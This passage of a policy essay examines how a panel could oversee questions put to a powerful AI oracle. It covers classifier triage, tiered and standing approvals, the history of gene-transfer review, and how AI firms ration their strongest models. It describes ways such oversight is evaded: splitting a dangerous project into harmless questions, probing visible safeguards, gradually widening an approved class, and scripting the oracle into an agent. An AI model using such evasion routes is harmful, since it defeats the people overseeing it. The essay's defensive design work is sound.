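Users are still worse off with the weaker answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%, though some of that difference may come from the tasks themselves. The safeguards also lowered its score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. Much of that drop probably came from questions that got no answer at all, since outside software doesn't switch models unless its developer sets this up, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

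For an oracle, diversion would combine well with the data centres' system of exceptions. Suppose the sorter diverts 5% of questions, or 500 a day, and 3% of the people who asked them say the weaker answer isn't good enough. The panel then gets 15 requests a day, which it can handle. Someone with a dangerous question can ask for a review too, but they can't get the oracle's answer until a person has read it. The weaker AI must be unable to give a dangerous answer itself.

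Letting the sorter mark cases as uncertain can also reduce false flags. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested programs that check whether passport-style photographs meet the official rules. One method reduced false flags to 1.5% by asking for a new photograph in 7.3% of cases. In the example, 7.3% would be 730 questions a day, which is far too many for the panel, but the software could ask users to reword those questions or send the questions to the weaker AI.

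User complaints will probably push the operators to make the sorter less sensitive. Anthropic invites users to report requests that it blocked by mistake, and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. But hardly anyone who wanted a dangerous answer will report getting one. Unless the operators separately measure how many dangerous questions the sorter misses, they will learn far more about false flags than about misses, and may loosen the sorter too much.

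### Dangerous projects split into harmless questions

Someone could divide a dangerous project into questions that are each harmless. A sorter that checks one question at a time may let them all through, and a human reviewer who sees only one of them would probably let it through too.

Data centres have the same problem. If a hospital publishes the average salary of its ten surgeons in one table and the average for nine of them in another, each table may be safe on its own, but anyone with both can work out what the tenth earns. Smith and colleagues call this a major problem for every data centre, with "no current satisfactory solution". The version of SACRO that Preen and colleagues describe doesn't compare outputs with one another, partly because centres often lack clear rules for doing so.

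The number of comparisons grows very quickly with the number of questions. An oracle that receives 5,000 questions a year would leave reviewers with about 12.5 million pairs and 21 billion groups of three to compare. People can't check them all, so software would have to pick out related questions for a person to read together.

AI companies have started to look for misuse across many requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly for this purpose. OpenAI scans conversations with ChatGPT agent and has specialists in biological threats help review suspicious accounts. It expects that someone trying to cause serious biological harm would have to keep using the model for weeks or months. An oracle with a small group of identified users could keep a complete record for years, so its reviewers could see everything a project had asked.

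Random sampling should also select whole projects. Suppose a dangerous project consists of 20 questions. If the panel reads a random 1% of all questions, it has a 1.7% chance of seeing two or more from that project. If it reads every question from a random 1% of projects, it has a 1% chance of seeing all 20, for about the same amount of work. Seeing the whole project is much more useful, because two harmless-looking questions may not reveal what the asker is doing.

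### Questions unlike any the sorter has seen

A sorter learns from examples, so its measured error rate applies only to dangers like those in its training and tests. Suppose one dangerous question in ten is of a new kind, and the sorter catches only 10% of those. It would then catch 86.5% of all dangerous questions instead of 95%, and miss about 49 a year instead of 18. A 1% random sample would include one of the missed questions of the new kind about every three years.

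The data centres send unfamiliar requests to an expert. If 1–2% of an oracle's questions were unfamiliar, the panel would get 100 to 200 a day at first. The number should fall as the experts write rules for each new type of question, but it might not fall very far, because people use an oracle largely to explore new subjects.

Writing a rule is also riskier for an oracle's questions than for heat maps. Once an expert has classed heat maps as safe, the next heat map will probably be safe too. But the delivery company's question about routes was of a familiar type, and earlier questions like it had done no harm, so a sorter that looks for unfamiliar questions would have passed it.

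The operators could refuse every question for which they have no rule, as microdata.no does. Or they could take the milder step of diverting those questions, as Anthropic did with biology questions at Fable 5's launch. Either policy protects well against new dangers that come in an unfamiliar form, but it also keeps the oracle from answering questions on the new subjects where it might help most.

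### Does triage hand the decision to a machine?

In the example, people read about 1% of the questions and a program approves the other 99%, so this is no longer prior review. Someone who wanted human approval because they distrust machine judgment has good reason to object.

As supporters of triage can point out, people still choose how sensitive the sorter is, test it and read what it flags, but this gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the settings. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic also limited the help it gave with developing advanced AI, without telling the users affected. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that critics objected that users couldn't tell when their answers had been weakened. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic apologised within days and promised to make the diversions visible. It explained that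 hidden safeguards can be narrower, with fewer false flags, because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses.

An oracle's operators would face the same trade-off. They could at least tell users when the sorter has flagged a question, and give outside auditors the sorter's settings and both of its error rates. The sorter should not be a copy of the oracle, because a flaw in the oracle's aims might then affect the sorter too.

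For an institution that insists on asking 10,000 questions a day, triage is clearly better than random reading. If the panel read 20 of those questions at random and the rest went straight to the oracle, it would see only 0.2% of the dangerous ones. With a sorter precise enough to flag no more questions than the panel can read, the sorter and panel together could stop 76% of them.

But the institution could also ask fewer questions. If it admitted only 20 a day and the panel read them all, a dangerous question would arrive about every 500 days at the same base rate. A panel that stops 80% of dangerous questions would let one through roughly every seven years, compared with 88 a year under triage. However, 9,980 questions a day would go unasked, so the case for triage depends on how valuable their answers are.

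## Levels of approval, and approving users or projects in place of questions

In triage, a program selects, question by question, which ones a person reads. An institution can also set rules for this in advance. Under tiered approval, each class of question has its own approver and level of scrutiny. Under standing approval, reviewers approve a class of questions, a person or a project once, and later questions within the terms of that approval go straight to the oracle. The two work well together because reviewers can keep full review for new or high-stakes questions and give familiar ones a lighter check or none. Medical ethics boards and the FBI both use levels of approval.

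### A three-level scheme

The panel of twelve might use a scheme like this one, in which all the times are assumptions:

| Level | Questions | Approver | Time limit | What moves a question up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those within a standing approval | Software that compares the question with the terms of the approval | Immediate | A subject or form of answer outside the terms, or a random draw |
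| 2 | Familiar types without a standing approval | One trained reviewer, for ten minutes | One working day | The reviewer can't predict what kind of answer will come back, or it could help someone attack people or computers |
| 3 | New types and high stakes | Three specialists, for an hour each | Five working days | The specialists disagree, so the operators' board decides |

If a time limit passes without a decision, the question should go up a level. If it went to the oracle instead, an overloaded panel would in effect approve any question it didn't decide in time.

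Suppose 400 questions arrive each day, with 320 at level 1, 68 at level 2 and 12 at level 3. Level 2 takes about 11 hours of the panel's time and level 3 takes 36, so the panel uses about 47 of its 60 hours. If every question got a full review, the panel could handle only 20 a day.

The load depends mostly on how many questions reach the top level. If 24 a day belonged there, reviewing them alone would take 72 hours. The easiest way for a busy panel to cope would be to classify some of them as familiar, even though they belonged at the top level.

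The scheme also stops fewer dangerous questions than full review. Suppose 60% of dangerous questions reach level 3, where the specialists stop 80% of them, and 20% reach level 2, where a ten-minute reading stops 30% of them. The remaining 20% pass at level 1, so the panel stops 54% of all dangerous questions.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, uses a finer scale for experiments that alter or combine DNA. Its *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018) lists six classes. For the riskiest experiments, such as making a microbe resistant to an important drug, researchers needed approval from a local biosafety committee and from NIH, after review by a national committee and 15 days of public comment. In a much lower class, researchers can start work as soon as they notify the local committee. The lowest class is exempt.

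An oracle's operators could copy the notification class by answering a question at once and having a reviewer read it the same day. This would suit questions whose answers take months to put to harmful use, since the operators would still have time to step in.

### What a standing approval saves

Suppose the panel spends 30 person-hours examining a project's purpose, staff, security and expected questions. If the project then asks 500 questions, the review averages 3.6 person-minutes per question. Reviewing the questions one at a time, at three person-hours each, would take 1,500 person-hours.

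Approving a whole project also means waiting for review only once. A chain of 20 dependent questions that would spend 40 working days in individual review can start after one decision, and the asker can then work through it at their own pace.

Standing approval is an obvious alternative to reviewing the same thing repeatedly. Enama, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review*, counted more than 100 local biosafety reviews in ten years for HIV vaccines from their own institute. Vaccines based on canarypox, a bird virus, still needed these reviews even though more than 20 years of use in people had shown no sign of a risk to public health.

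Unlike review of every question, standing approval doesn't keep people from turning the oracle into an agent. An approved project could run a script all night that asks the oracle what to do, carries out the answer and asks again. A daily limit on questions would slow this down, but far less than a human reviewer would.

### From reviewing every gene-transfer trial to reviewing none

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) went from full review to no review over about 25 years. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) gives the fullest account. NIH created the committee in 1974, when scientists had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms and many people feared the results. In the 1980s it also took on human gene transfer, in which doctors put genetic material into a patient, often using a modified virus as the carrier,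 or vector.

At first the committee reviewed the written plan for every trial from institutions that received NIH money for this kind of research. Scientists, ethicists and members of the public discussed the plans in open meetings. By the end of 1992 the committee had recommended 37 plans for approval, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1993).

The number of applications then grew quickly, and many were similar. Brown reports in *Zooming Through Review* that the committee gave up case-by-case review in the summer of 1995, under pressure from researchers who wanted faster decisions. It continued to review only unfamiliar protocols, such as those with a new vector. A research director at a gene-therapy company welcomed the end of "silly case-by-case review".

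In 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee. After public resistance it kept the committee as an adviser, but took away its power to approve protocols. The share that went to a public review continued to fall:

| Period | Share reviewed in public | How a protocol reached the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 100% | Automatically |
| 2002 | 37% | Members picked those that raised new issues |
| 2012 | 20% | Members picked those that raised new issues |
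| April 2016 to August 2018 | 1% (3 of 275) | A local board asked and NIH agreed, or NIH's director stepped in |
| From April 2019 | None | No route |

The figures for 1992 to 2012 come from the Institute of Medicine, and the count of three in 275 comes from RAPS (2018), an association of regulatory professionals.

The 2016 rule followed advice from the Institute of Medicine, which had concluded that NIH could no longer justify the existing level of review. As NIH (2016) explains, a local ethics or biosafety board first had to decide that a protocol would benefit significantly from national review. The protocol also had to meet at least one of three criteria:

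- It used a vector, genetic material or delivery method for the first time in people.
- Its safety data came from a new and unconfirmed preclinical model.
- It carried possible toxic effects that were not widely known, so the local board would struggle to judge them.

NIH had ten working days to answer a board's request. Its director could also require review of a protocol that raised significant scientific, social or ethical concerns.

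In August 2018 the heads of NIH and of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, proposed ending national review of individual gene-transfer protocols. NIH's main reasons were that researchers had to send the same plans, amendments and safety reports to both agencies, which no other field of clinical research had to do, and that very few protocols had qualified for review under the 2016 rule. The change took effect in April 2019. The FDA and local boards still review gene-transfer trials.

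### Did the committee learn, or did oversight erode?

The case for learning is that the methods became familiar and other bodies became able to judge them. Wilson, in *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done*, supports the end of the committee's reviews, although he calls himself a loyal fan. He recalls that the committee's public advice sometimes conflicted with the FDA's confidential advice, which delayed trials while researchers tried to reconcile the two. Wilson and his collaborators had presented ten protocols to the committee, so he had an interest in faster decisions but also first-hand knowledge of the delays.

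The committee still reviewed novel trials under the narrower rules. In June 2016, two months after the stricter rule took effect, it publicly reviewed the first trial of immune cells edited with CRISPR, a tool for making precise changes to DNA.

Full review had not prevented the field's best-known disaster either, the death of Jesse Gelsinger in 1999. He was a patient in a trial of gene transfer for a rare liver disorder. The committee had that trial on its agenda in December 1995, according to NIH minutes. Investigators later criticised how the researchers had reported serious side effects and how the FDA had shared information with NIH. A more careful review of the plan would not have corrected these later failures in reporting.

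Finch and Gostin (2026), in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, describe the opposing view of Cargill, who argues that the 2019 change left nobody to deal properly with the social and ethical questions. Her example is xenotransplantation, or transplanting animal organs into people. NIH had turned the RAC into a broader forum called NExTRAC, which named xenotransplantation as a possible topic at its first meeting but never properly took it up. In May 2025 the government told NExTRAC's members that it would close the forum too, as part of a drive for efficiency.

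NIH's argument from the small number of reviews is weaker than it looks, partly because NIH wrote the rule that kept the number low. At the 2012 rate, about 55 of the 275 protocols would have had a public review, but only three did. The 2016 rule was meant to cause part of that fall. But some local boards may also have missed what was new in a protocol, or chosen not to request a review because it would delay their own researchers. We can't tell from the count how much each explanation contributed.

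An institution that is learning should keep collecting evidence about the cases it no longer reviews. Until 2019, NIH registered every protocol and received reports of side effects, so it could have noticed if the unreviewed trials were going badly. It then stopped accepting protocols and reports, and *How IRBs Can Fill in the RAC Gap* (2019) notes that NIH's national database closed. The FDA still receives safety data but can't publish much of it, and Wilson regrets that researchers can no longer learn from one another's early results.

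The reductions of 1995 and 2016 therefore look mostly like learning. The 2019 change mixes learning with erosion, because it removed both real duplication and useful public data. Closing NExTRAC looks more like erosion, because efficiency is not evidence that new biotechnologies need less discussion.

An oracle's panel would find it harder to learn from experience, because a dangerous answer might do no visible harm for years, while doctors can measure side effects in patients. The FDA was also reviewing gene-transfer trials whether or not the RAC did, but an oracle's panel might be the only regulator.

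### How AI developers ration their strongest models

AI developers have begun to give standing approval to organisations that want to use their most capable models. They vet the organisation, and sometimes its purpose, and then let it ask any question the terms allow.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. The company offered it for defensive security work through Project Glasswing, whose first members included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Fortune (2026) reports that about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could scan their own systems and open-source code.

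Eight weeks later, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each new organisation must first meet security requirements, and predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such capabilities. At 30 person-hours per application, the panel of twelve could vet 200 organisations in 100 working days, but 200,000 would take 400 years. So approving users also runs into the capacity problem, though much later than approving questions does.

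By November Anthropic had opened two application routes for the latest version, one for security teams and one for life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this version is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas. Anthropic therefore runs two levels of approval, with automatic filters for the public and vetting for users who need more access.

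Anthropic keeps approved customers' data for 30 days by default, as it does with Fable 5. But some security customers already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data, and they can keep that agreement until Anthropic can run automated monitoring on data in the customers' own systems. Until then, Anthropic will have no stored questions from these customers to examine if it later suspects misuse.

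Google has also withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, a decision AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) dates to 30 September. Google gives early access to advanced models through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which favours defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Outsiders may find such choices hard to judge. When Google restricted an earlier security model in July, it published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

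Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required services to get its approval before letting their own users reach its models directly. An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need this approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Once approved, a service must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse. OpenAI thus relies on the service to monitor the end users, whom OpenAI may never have vetted.

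Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the EconoTimes report gives a time limit for a decision. Without one, an applicant can't tell a slow decision from a refusal.

### A trusted user with a bad question

Vetting users only prevents dangers that come from people with bad intentions. If such people ask half of all dangerous questions, and vetting keeps out 90% of them, it stops 45% of dangerous questions, assuming each would have asked the same number of dangerous questions. Vetting doesn't stop the other half, which come from honest users who don't see the danger, such as the delivery company whose question about routes led to a way of breaking encryption.

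In computer security, the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on whose software it concerns. A company that asks how to break into its own program can repair the flaw, so its approval could cover only code that it owns. Software could enforce that limit by rejecting any other code. The limit doesn't work for open-source code, because a flaw in it also exposes everyone else who runs it, and a dishonest employee could sell the answer before anyone repairs it.

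A standing approval should be limited to a named purpose as well as a named user. If an approved virology laboratory asks about power stations, the question should go to a reviewer. The operators also need to look at whole projects afterwards, because a trusted user can split a dangerous plan into questions that each fall within the terms of the approval.

### A class that widens year by year

Suppose the panel gives standing approval to questions about the stability of battery materials. Someone then asks which materials overheat, and that seems close enough to be covered. The next question is about materials that release their energy quickly, and the one after that is about making the release faster. Each question resembles the one before, but after a few more steps the approval covers questions about explosives.

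The panel can prevent some of this by comparing each new question only with the examples it originally approved. It could also let a separate group decide whether to widen the exempt class, because overworked reviewers benefit from a larger one.

Gradual change is hard to notice. Between 1992 and 2002, the share of gene-transfer protocols that received a public review fell by an average of about 9% a year, so the drop in any one year may not have looked like a decision to give up most of the reviews.

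A clean record is also a poor reason to exempt a class of questions when dangerous ones are rare. If the panel has reviewed 5,000 questions of one type and found no dangerous ones, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,700 are dangerous. That limit is six times the assumed base rate of 1 in 10,000, so the class might still be more dangerous than average. The reviewers should have a positive reason to think the answers are safe, for example that the oracle may only choose from options they have already checked.

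An institution can tighten the rules again after loosening them. OpenAI once reviewed apps built on its models. According to its list of policy changes, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register, relying on monitoring instead. Four years later it brought back approval, but only for services that pass on direct access to its models.

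### Urgent questions

An emergency exception lets someone act before the ordinary review is complete. The RAC had to create one quickly. In late 1992 a cancer specialist, Ivor Royston, asked to give an unproven gene therapy to a 51-year-old woman with a brain tumour who had less than two months to live. The committee discussed the case in December without making a recommendation, and its next regular meeting was in March.

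NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, approved the treatment herself after the FDA had permitted it. The FDA regarded the treatment as an extension of earlier trials that used the same vector. Healy told the committee that she had acted only after receiving assurances that the treatment posed no significant risk to the health of the patient or the public. At the same meeting, a senior official of the National Cancer Institute said that such decisions should depend on safety and not on proof that the treatment works.

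The case also showed how influence can decide who gets an exception. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Compassionate Approvals’ for Unproven Gene Therapies OKd* reports that Senator Tom Harkin, who chaired the subcommittee that funds NIH, had forwarded the request. The patient's sister-in-law had worked on his campaign. Harkin said he had only asked NIH to set up guidelines for such requests, and Healy denied that politics had played a part.

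In January 1993 the committee voted nine to three to allow emergency approvals, provided the director later justified each one to its members. Other requests for a single patient would go through normal review, according to Pink Sheet, a trade publication. By 2019, according to NIH, treating one patient under the FDA's programme for experimental medicines was exempt because it no longer counted as research under NIH's guidelines, even outside an emergency. The treatment still needed approval from the FDA, but not from the local biosafety committee.

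For an oracle, two reviewers on call could decide within an hour whether an urgent question may skip the queue. They could accept weak evidence that the answer will be useful, as Healy did with the treatment, but should still refuse if the answer could seriously endanger other people. During an attack on a hospital's computers, for example, they might approve a question about fixing the vulnerability the attackers used, but not one about breaking into the attackers' systems. The full panel would review the decision within a few days. Each exception should cover only one question or last only a few hours, so that it doesn't become a standing approval.

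### Expiry dates, audits and refusal counts

An expiry date ends an approval unless the user applies to renew it, but renewals take up reviewers' time. If 500 projects renew every year and each renewal takes ten person-hours, the panel spends a third of its 15,000 hours on renewals. The operators might approve a project for one year and a whole class of questions for two or three. They might review approvals sooner if the oracle becomes much more capable, because a class of questions that used to be safe may then be dangerous.

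Outside auditors should test every level with planted questions. This matters most at Level 1, because no person reads the questions there and a mistake in the terms of one approval could let hundreds through. The auditors should also check whether questions have moved to lower levels over time, and whether the people who moved them were under pressure to clear a backlog. They can do this only if the operators keep the questions, so approvals that allow a user's questions to go unstored should be very rare.

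Unlike the FBI, which keeps no record of refusals, the operators should publish how many requests they refuse, approve as emergencies and move up a level, and how many approvals they revoke. Counts for each level would show sudden changes, such as a fall in refusals just after the number of users doubles.

But people can misuse a low count, as the RAC's history suggests. If the top level receives only three questions a year, a manager may propose closing it to save money. The auditors could submit 20 test questions that belong at the top level and count how many reach it. If 19 do, the low count probably means that few such questions exist. If only two do, the lower levels are failing to pass them on, and closing the top level would hide that.
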